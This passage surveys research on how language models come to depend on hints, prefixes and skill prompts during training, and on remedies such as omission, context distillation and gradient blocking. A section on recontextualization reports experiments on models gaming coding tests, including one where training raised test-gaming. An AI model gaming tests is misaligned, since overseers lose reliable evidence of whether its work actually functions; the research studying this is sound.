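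In *ADHint*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) included hints in the training loss. They used the openings of larger teacher models' answers as hints, with longer hints for harder questions. When they trained on every hint token at full strength, the model drifted toward the teacher's style. Its unhinted answers quickly approached the length of its hinted ones, and its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, collapsed in both.

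Their remedy multiplies the gradient on each hint token by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor depends on the ratio of the model's entropy at that token to its average entropy over the continuation it wrote itself. A ratio of 1 gives a factor of 1. With their recommended setting, ratios of 0.75 and 1.5 both give 0.71, and ratios below 0.5 or above 2 give zero. The method therefore masks hint tokens where the model is much more or less certain than in its own writing.

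They also mask the whole hint whenever an attempt has a zero or negative advantage. The hint comes from a correct solution, so a penalty for a later mistake would also make the model less likely to produce those correct steps. Removing this mask often made entropy rise suddenly. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks for a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model.

| Training | Average accuracy |
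|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 57.2 |
| ADHint | 59.2 |
| ADHint without gradient scaling | 55.9 |
| ADHint without masking hints in failed attempts | 57.6 |

Scoring the hint without the scaling factor was therefore worse than using no hints. But a stricter threshold, which masks more of the hint, did worse than the recommended one, so some direct training on the teacher's text seems to have helped.

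A model that drifts in this way imitates the hint even when the hint is absent, which is a different problem from needing it. Zhang and colleagues also report a failure that looks more like dependence. When they put hinted and unhinted attempts into one group to compute advantages, the reward for hinted attempts kept rising while the reward for unhinted attempts collapsed.

Suppose one of four unhinted attempts succeeds and three of four hinted attempts succeed. After GRPO's usual scaling, every success has an advantage of 1 and every failure has an advantage of −1.

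| Attempt | Number | Pooled advantage | Advantage after ADHint's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted, correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unhinted, wrong | 3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Hinted, correct | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Hinted, wrong | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |

With pooled advantages, the hinted successes have a total weight of 3 and the unhinted success has a weight of 1. All three hinted successes begin with the same teacher text, so they all train the model to write it. The correction gives each kind of success a total weight of 2.

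The size of this effect is uncertain. Removing the correction lowered the average benchmark score only from 59.2 to 57.7, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in unhinted performance. The researchers may have tested the model before the collapse, as they did with competing methods whose training crashed.

A hint can do harm even when it is not scored. GHPO, a rival method in the same study, puts the hint in the question. It averaged 48.1, about nine points below GRPO without hints. Zhang and colleagues blame its long, fixed hints, which pushed the training reward above 0.9 and left the model worse at reasoning without them. Dependence on hints would produce this result, but the evidence comes from a competitor's rerun of GHPO on unusually long solutions.

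### Hint reliance

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to tell which hints will leave the model with something useful. They define *hint reliance* as the difference in an answer's log-probability with and without the hint:

$$\rho=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The value is near zero if the model could almost as easily have written the answer without the hint, and large if the answer was likely only because of the hint.

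Their example is a problem that requires factoring $x^2-5x+6$. A general hint suggests factoring the left-hand side, and a specific hint gives the result, $(x-2)(x-3)$. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model finds the factors itself 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with the general hint. With the specific hint, it starts 90% of the time with a line that uses the factors without deriving them, compared with 1% of the time without a hint. Suppose also that either opening always leads to the right answer and that the rest of the solution is equally likely with or without the hint.

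| | General hint | Specific hint |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the hint | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of the same solution without it | 30% | 1% |
| Hint reliance | $\log(0.60/0.30)=0.69$ | $\log(0.90/0.01)=4.50$ |

The specific hint produces more successes, but they reinforce a solution that the model would hardly ever begin on its own.

Xia and colleagues prove a bound that connects reliance to success without the hint. If $p_h$ and $p$ are the success rates with and without it, and $\rho_c$ is the average reliance of correct answers, then

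$$p\ \ge\ p_h\,e^{-\rho_c}$$

In the example, the bound guarantees an unhinted success rate of at least 30% when calculated from the general hint and at least 1% when calculated from the specific one. The true unhinted rate is 31% in both cases because the model is the same. The bound therefore describes a model at one moment and does not predict the effect of training. After training, it would guarantee good unhinted performance only if the hinted success rate had risen and reliance had stayed low.

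A hint that has no effect also produces low reliance. Xia and colleagues therefore train a second model to write hints, and its reward is the chance that a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as reliance grows. This second model receives the reference solution and one failed attempt. The first model practises with the best-scoring hint and is tested without hints.

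| Training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Learned hints, reliance ignored | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned hints, reliance penalised | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Penalising reliance raised average scores on maths benchmarks by 0.9 and 1.5 points, and scores on two broader tests by 0.8 and 1.8 points. The researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its benchmark accuracy, which tends to inflate scores, so the smaller differences could partly be due to chance.

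Without the penalty, reliance on the hints rose steadily during training. The solving model may have been growing more dependent on them, but the hints were changing too. They were longer and contained more mathematics than the penalised hints, so we can't tell from the rise how much the solving model itself had changed.

In practice, the method divides reliance by the length of the answer, so it can miss a hint that matters at only one point. If the solution to the factoring problem were 500 tokens long, the specific hint's reliance of 4.50 would average 0.009 per token and reduce the hint-writer's reward by only about 3%. One of the paper's low-reliance hints, for a geometry problem whose correct answer is exactly 25, describes the result as "just above 25".

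The wording of a hint also affects how much the model relies on it. Xia and colleagues append the hint to the question without introducing it, because a phrase such as "Here is a hint" led the model to begin its answers with "Given the hint". A model would be unlikely to write that when there is no hint.

### Learning the end of a solution first

Training on partial solutions provides the best evidence that masked hints don't always create dependence. An artificial task from a proof in *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why such training might help. The model has to guess a hidden string of zeros and ones and is rewarded only if every digit is right. With 20 digits, a random guess succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the first 19 digits are supplied and masked, half the attempts succeed, so the model quickly learns the last digit. It can then learn the digit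 before that, and so on.

Suppose training always supplies at least the first eight digits. A model that stored a separate response for every prefix would learn the last twelve digits and nothing about the first eight. Its success rate without a prefix would still rise from one in a million to one in 256, because it could finish correctly whenever it guessed the first eight. Researchers call this *stitching*. To do better, the model would need to change how it chooses the first eight digits, which it was never trained to produce, and that could happen only through weights shared with later positions.

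Setlur and colleagues found signs of such a change in real language models. They gave the model the first part of a correct solution to each hard maths problem, called a prefix, and masked the gradient on it. In one set of experiments, the model trained only on problems with a prefix. Accuracy rose first at prefix lengths near those used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix. They call this *back-generalization*.

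They also tracked strategies by searching answers for keywords. On one problem, a theorem that appeared in many of the prefixes became less common in the model's answers during training, while another theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of answers, became more common. The same shifts appeared in the early part of unprefixed answers. Stitching alone would not change how the model begins an answer, so this suggests that some of what the model learned from prefixed problems transferred to unprefixed ones through the shared weights. The analysis covers only two problems, and keywords identify strategies only roughly.

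Prefix length affected how well the learning transferred. When the model trained with only very long prefixes, its performance without a prefix was slow to improve, though 800 steps of training still produced some gains. When the prefixes came from a different family of models, long ones led to only limited transfer even after 800 steps.

Transfer also required related material. In another experiment, the model practised on one problem with a different problem and its full solution in the context. One pair was a puzzle about scheduling games between teams and another about friendships among 300 people, both of which reduce to counting connections in a network. After practising the scheduling puzzle with the friendship puzzle in context, the model solved the scheduling puzzle at least once in four attempts 63% of the time, compared with only 18% after practising it alone. It also solved the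 friendship puzzle 60% of the time, although it had never trained to answer it. Pairing unrelated problems gave no such benefit.

Training barely changed the probability of the solution text in the model's context, and the trained model preferred a different route to the answer. The model had therefore learned from the masked text without learning to recite it, as in the experiments with masked author names.

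In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues used three prefixed versions of each problem and one without a prefix. On the unprefixed training problems, this method was more accurate than the strongest alternative with the same computing budget, by 45 points for a Llama model and 30 points for a Qwen model. They also prove that any policy that does best on the mixture does best on the unprefixed problems, assuming that the prefixes come from correct solutions and that some version of the model could write those solutions from scratch. That version would be perfect on both kinds of problem, so a model that failed without prefixes could not match its total. The proof depends on including unprefixed problems because without them, such a model could have the best total.

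### Revisiting the hint

Qu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Reuse your FLOPs*, put part of a human-written solution in the prompt and tell the model to build on it. They try a few evenly spaced lengths and use the shortest one that lets the original model succeed at least once. Half the training problems include this guidance. The table gives results on 256 hard problems without guidance.

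| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without guidance | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with guidance on half the problems | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The human solutions helped much more as context than as training targets. This difference may not be due entirely to how the solutions were used, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also differ in other ways, and the solutions were written in a style unlike the model's own reasoning.

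To test why the guidance transfers, Qu and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the prompt forbade the model from repeating, paraphrasing or referring to the partial solution, so it had to continue from where the solution stopped. The model succeeded more often with guidance and less often without it, which widened the dependence gap.

Their explanation is that a reasoning model often goes back over earlier steps. Doing so with guidance takes it to states that it could also reach unaided, and it can still use what it learns there later. This is a looser form of stitching, in which the model only needs to reach a similar internal state rather than produce the same sequence of words.

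The loss mask may be another reason. When the model restates a hint, it samples those tokens itself, so they count toward the loss. Successful attempts then train it to produce the hint's ideas in its own words. If it has to continue without restating the hint, those ideas remain only in masked text, and its answer starts partway through a solution, where it would rarely start without guidance. Such an answer would have high hint reliance.

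Guidance also preserved progress on hard problems when Qu and colleagues added easy ones. With 1,000 easy problems in the training set, single-attempt success on the hard set was 2.2% without guidance and 14.0% with it. Easy problems provide rewards from the start, so they can dominate training unless hints make some of the hard problems solvable.

### Retrieved passages

A model that uses a search engine also reads text it did not write, but search results will still be available after training. An answer that faithfully uses a retrieved passage will have high reliance, which is appropriate because the model is meant to depend on that text.

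The mask is useful because retrieved tokens are not the model's actions. Suppose a transcript contains a 20-token query, 500 tokens of retrieved passages and an 80-token answer. Without a mask, five-sixths of the terms in the policy gradient would be for text the search engine returned. A correct answer would train the model to write those passages, including any irrelevant ones, and a wrong answer would train it not to write them, even if they were accurate. With the mask, the advantage applies only to the query and the answer.

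*Search-R1* and *ZeroSearch* measured the gains from masking with the retrieved passages in the model's context, which is the right test for a search system. A model trained with hints has to be tested without them, because it won't have them when it is used.

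## Ways to reduce the dependence

When a model fails without its scaffold, a trainer can leave the scaffold out of some examples, change the prompt paired with each training answer, or keep gradients from the answer's loss from reaching the scaffold.

### Omitting the scaffold from some examples

In the two-weight example, a single training example without the scaffold rules out the dependent solution, and Gao and colleagues had to leave web domains off only 10% of documents. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared much higher omission rates. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agent hints on using office software, recorded its work, and trained it to respond the same way with most of the hints missing. Each section of the hints was equally likely to be omitted, and the loss covered only the agent's responses. The table gives success without hints, with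 standard errors.

| Chance of omitting each section | Office tasks solved without hints |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77.2% ± 2.5 |
| 70% | 76.4% ± 1.7 |
| 90% | 82.8% ± 3.2 |
| 100% | 79.4% ± 0.8 |

The 90% rate also did best on a second benchmark of database questions. But on the office tasks, its lead over omitting every hint is only about one standard error. The results for 50% and 100% are also close, so showing the hints half the time did little harm. Alakuijala and colleagues suggest that keeping a few hints encourages the model to continue using new information in its prompt.

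In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) found that a lower omission rate was enough. They taught a three-billion-parameter Llama model to translate strings of letters in five steps, each with its own phrasebook. The training input included the phrasebook rules needed for each string, but the loss excluded them. When the rules were always present in training, the model failed without them at test time. When each rule had a 20% chance of being omitted, the model eventually translated perfectly without any rules in its input, and it needed about a tenth as many training examples as a model trained without rules.

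A string of 30 letters takes 75 look-ups, so at a 20% omission rate the model almost certainly never saw an example with all its rules missing. It must therefore have learned the rules separately, from examples that lacked only some of them. Zhu and colleagues also found that the model learned only those rules whose omission raised the training loss. So if a trainer always omits the same half of a prompt, the model will probably still depend on the other half.

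Raising the omission rate gradually, from 0 to 100% over the first 60% of training, worked faster still. In a simplified mathematical model of the task, the gradient identified a missing rule more reliably when few other rules were missing, which is a reason to start with a low rate. The method also needs a model that can already use the scaffold. The Llama model did not learn the task without earlier training on other phrasebooks.

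Gradually withdrawing the text can close the gap in reinforcement learning too. *SKILL0* (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks while slowly withdrawing its *skills*, which are written instructions for a type of task. The agent then solved 87.9% of the tasks without the skills and 86.3% with them.

But even when the gap closes, training without the scaffold may work better and take less time. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) reran this method on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method reached 81.0% after 19.1 hours of training, while ordinary reinforcement learning without skills reached 92.0% after 5.7 hours.

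A schedule can also withdraw hints before the model has learned to work without them. The schedule in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) removes pieces of a problem's hint after a fixed number of attempts. If the model still can't solve the problem by then, it may go back to earning no reward.

### Training the answer without the scaffold

A trainer can use the scaffold to obtain better answers without training the model to rely on it. The model generates an answer $y$ with the task $x$ and the scaffold $s$ in its prompt. The trainer then deletes the scaffold from the prompt and trains on the same answer, replacing the loss $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,s)$ with $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$.

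Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this approach *context distillation*. They wanted the effect of a long prompt without the space it takes up in the input. Their version trains the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

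Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) removed the intermediate steps from the output as well. Their model first solved a problem step by step and was then trained to give only the final answer.

It is less clear whether deleting the scaffold works better than keeping it in the training input. Liu, He and colleagues had Qwen models with four and nine billion parameters write solutions with a skill in the prompt. They trained each model on its own successful solutions, with the skill either kept or deleted, and tested it without the skill. The last two columns show how often the trained model cited the missing skill during testing, with the final column for a version that masks such citations during training.

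| Model and task | Solved, skill kept | Solved, skill deleted | Cites the skill, skill deleted | Cites the skill, citations masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, household | 76.3% | 83.9% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| 4B, shopping | 35.4% | 39.2% | 46.0% | 3.4% |
| 4B, grid puzzles | 5.25% | 13.25% | 15.75% | 1.25% |
| 9B, household | 74.8% | 82.8% | 33.9% | 1.8% |
| 9B, shopping | 43.0% | 46.8% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
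| 9B, grid puzzles | 20.0% | 27.5% | 37.25% | 10.25% |

Deleting the skill was better in all six comparisons, by 3.8 to 8.0 points. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AutoMaster*, with models of the same family and sizes. They also tested without the skill, but keeping it in the training input beat deleting it by 2.15 to 4.01 points in all six comparisons on terminal, search and software tasks. They suggest that the instructions help the model connect a behaviour with the rule behind it.

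The two studies used different tasks, and Chen and colleagues took their solutions from a stronger model. Their training data also combined different skills for different tasks and could include solutions written without any skill, whereas every training solution in the other study came with skill guidance. The variation in Chen and colleagues' data may have worked like random omission, which would make keeping the skills less risky. Neither study tested this explanation.

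Deleting the steps that load outside text can make a model less likely to load text it still needs. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained models on real agent sessions after removing the steps that loaded general-purpose skills. The eight-billion-parameter model improved by 54.4% on a judge's quality score when it had no skills. But on tasks that called for a specialised skill, such as one describing a private system, it tried to load one only 13.2% of the time, down from 50.0% before training.

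Adding one unedited session for every four edited ones restored that rate to 52.6% and reduced the quality gain to 42.8%. A trainer therefore has to decide which text the model should learn not to depend on.

### When the answer refers to the missing text

An answer written with a scaffold may mention the scaffold. While solving a grid puzzle, one model wrote of a file, "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." Once the trainer deletes the guidance, training rewards the model for citing text that is no longer there.

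Deleting the skill from the prompt even gives these phrases more weight in the update, and the words that depend most on the skill tend to get the largest gradients. Suppose the word "guidance" has a probability of 0.6 with the skill in the prompt and 0.01 without it. The gradient on its logit would be −0.4 with the skill and −0.99 without it.

Between 18% and 75% of the successful solutions that Liu, He and colleagues collected mentioned the skill. On 1,000 household tasks, telling the model not to mention it raised the rate from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because some answers cited the instruction itself. After 60 later reinforcement learning updates without skills, the models still cited missing guidance at 69–86% of the earlier rate, because a reward for success does not penalise a false citation.

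The simplest remedy is to discard answers that mention the extra text, as *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) did when training a model to grade answers. But this can waste a lot of data. It would have discarded 1,721 of the larger model's 2,281 successful solutions to grid puzzles.

Liu, He and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to find the offending sentences. One of its inputs is the difference between each token's log-probability with the skill and without it, which is hint reliance measured per token. A high value is not enough to identify an offending sentence, because a skill also makes sensible plans more likely. The classifier also uses the model's internal vectors, which contain information about the sentence's meaning.

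Masking the loss on those sentences cut citations by 72.5–94.6% without a statistically significant change in success. For the smaller model, this meant masking at most 1.21% of the answer tokens. Masking a similar share of randomly chosen sentences left the citation rate on shopping tasks at 49.4%, so the choice of sentences mattered. The masked sentences stay in the input, so the model could learn to rely on them when predicting later words. The steady success rates suggest that this did little harm here.

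Having a commercial model find and rewrite every reference in the larger model's grid solutions cost about $1,378. When the classifier chose which sentences to rewrite, the cost fell to $165. Masking those sentences required no further calls to the commercial model. Labelling the data for the classifier cost $464, but a trainer has to do that only once.

An answer can also depend on the missing text without mentioning it. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) defines *reference borrowing* as taking a necessary step or the final answer from a supplied solution without deriving or checking it. In the factoring problem from Xia and colleagues, an answer that simply starts with $(x-2)(x-3)$ borrows in this way, and masking sentences that cite the hint would not catch it.

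In some cases the model cannot learn what the scaffold supplied, as in the earlier example where only a hint reveals which of two equally common answers is right. Without the hint, the model can only guess on a new question, but it will state its guess as certain because all its training answers were stated that way. Context distillation suits procedures and habits that a model can store in its weights, but not facts that change from one question to the next.

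### Self-distillation and recontextualization

Context distillation trains the model on answers it wrote with help, and at test time it has to continue from its own unaided and perhaps mistaken steps. On-policy self-distillation has the model write its training answers without help. A copy of the model that can see extra information, such as a worked solution, then supplies better probabilities for each next token. *VASPO* (2026) gives a loss of this form:

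$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\Big(\mathrm{sg}\big[p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,s,y_{<t})\big]\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

$D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $\bar\theta$ stands for the copy's weights. The stop-gradient, sg, treats its contents as a constant. Training therefore changes how the model answers without the scaffold but does not train the copy to use the scaffold.

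The informed copy can still be a poor teacher. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that the method can suppress checking and self-correction. This is likely because a copy that is given the solution has little need to reconsider a step, so it assigns a low probability to words that begin a check. The model that learns from it still needs to check its steps because it doesn't have the solution.

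How much the extra information helps is also unclear. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites studies that found gains even when the copy did not have a solution to the current problem. Testing a copy that has an unrelated solution would help separate the value of the solution from the effect of giving the copy more text.

When Liu, He and colleagues tried plain self-distillation on household tasks, the success rate fell to zero. A version that also rewarded task success reached 88.3% and never cited a missing skill, but it took 9.3 hours. Context distillation with masked citations reached 85.0% in 1.25 hours, not counting the time to prepare its data.

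Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the prompt instead of deleting it. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages a bad behaviour, such as writing code that games its tests. Training then pairs those answers with a prompt that permits the behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues report that this makes models less likely to misbehave even when the training signal mistakenly rewards misbehaviour.

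Changing the prompt between generation and training can also make unwanted behavior more common. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues prompted a model to game coding tests, kept only the answers that did not, and trained the model on them without the prompt. The model then gamed tests more often, although none of the answers it was trained on did so. The reasoning in those answers may have reflected the original request. If so, filtering by the final result would not remove that reasoning.

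### Blocking the gradient or the attention

A trainer who wants to keep the scaffold in the training input could try to stop errors on the answer from changing how the network represents it. Let $h_t$ be the vector at masked position $t$ on entering an attention head. With a stop-gradient, a later position reads

$$k_t=W_K\,\mathrm{sg}(h_t),\qquad v_t=W_V\,\mathrm{sg}(h_t)$$

Wu and colleagues made the same cut in myopic training. It removes most of the masked-side update, but the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ still learn. If $h_r$ is the reading position's own vector and $q=W_Q h_r$ is its query, token $t$ contributes these gradients:

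$$W_V:\; a_t\,g\,h_t^{\top}\qquad W_K:\; \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_t}\,q\,h_t^{\top}\qquad W_Q:\; \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_t}\,k_t\,h_r^{\top}$$

As before, $a_t$ is the attention weight, $s_t$ the attention score, $g$ the gradient on the head's output and $d$ the length of the query. None of the three gradients has to be zero, so the model can still learn to find the scaffold and use its content.

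Changing the query alone is enough to increase the dependence, even if nothing changes at the scaffold's position. In the earlier example, a scaffold token and a task token have values of 1 and 0 and receive equal attention. Suppose their keys are fixed at 1 and −1, the query starts at 0, and only the query can change. The two score gradients, −0.094 and 0.094, then give a query gradient of −0.189. A step of size 1 raises the query to 0.189, which raises attention to the scaffold from 0.50 to 0.593 and widens the dependence gap by the same amount.

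Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, also used this kind of stop-gradient, though its design was meant to let the model use earlier text. It split long articles into segments and let each segment read stored vectors from the previous one, while the stop-gradient limited how far errors travelled back. *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) explains that training did not send gradients back through the stored vectors. The equations in *Language Modelling for Source Code with Transformer-XL* (2020) apply the key and value matrices to those vectors after the stop-gradient, so the matrices remained trainable.

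Even if the key and value computation at the prompt were also frozen, later positions could still learn to use the prompt, as Woo and colleagues found with *PrefillShare*. A stop-gradient can damage training if it blocks every gradient at the last position before the answer, because that position predicts the answer's first word. It should block only the gradients that come from later positions there.

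Blocking attention to the scaffold from every later position prevents the model from learning to read it, because the value and score gradients are both zero when $a_t=0$. But the model then gets no help from the scaffold, so it will go back to failing on problems it can solve only with a hint.

Blocking attention to the scaffold is more useful if the model first writes an answer with the scaffold visible and the trainer applies the block only when computing the loss on that answer. This is context distillation, except that the tokens keep their original positions. Blocking attention in a random share of examples is a form of random omission.

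Partially blocking attention may only move the dependence elsewhere. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), a few added tokens can attend to the prompt, and later text can attend to those tokens but not to the prompt. The model has to compress the prompt into the added tokens, and the answer then relies on the compressed version. The reliability flag in the corruption experiments left attention open and marked which tokens were unreliable, so it would not suit a scaffold whose content is correct.

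### Testing a model under four conditions

One can check whether a remedy has worked by testing the model on the same questions with the scaffold present, absent, reworded, and replaced by irrelevant text of equal length. The reworded version should keep the meaning but share as few words with the original as possible. The irrelevant text should have the same position and surrounding markers as the scaffold. If the scaffold is a hint, a hint from a different problem works well as the irrelevant text because it also matches the style.

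Suppose a trained model solves 80% of the problems with the original scaffold, 74% with a reworded one, 55% with irrelevant text and 50% with no added text (these numbers are invented).

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Present minus absent | 30 points | the whole dependence gap |
| Present minus reworded | 6 points | reliance on the exact wording |
| Reworded minus irrelevant | 19 points | reliance on the meaning |
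| Irrelevant minus absent | 5 points | reliance on having some text there |

The last three differences add up to the first. Most of the gap here comes from the scaffold's meaning, so training on different wordings would have little effect. The trainer could try omission or context distillation instead. If irrelevant text had brought the score back to 78%, the model would have depended on little more than the familiar format, and a modest amount of random omission might be enough.

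Irrelevant text can also distract a model. If a model scored 45% with irrelevant text and 50% with no text, comparing the scaffold only with irrelevant text would overstate how much the scaffold's meaning helps. Using several irrelevant texts and several rewordings makes the result less likely to depend on one unusual text or rewording.

As with any dependence gap, the results need comparing with those of the model before training and of a model trained without the scaffold.

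Scores alone may not show that a model still depends on the scaffold. In the skill experiments, models that cited missing guidance solved about as many tasks as models that did not, so someone also has to read the answers written without the scaffold and check for references to it.
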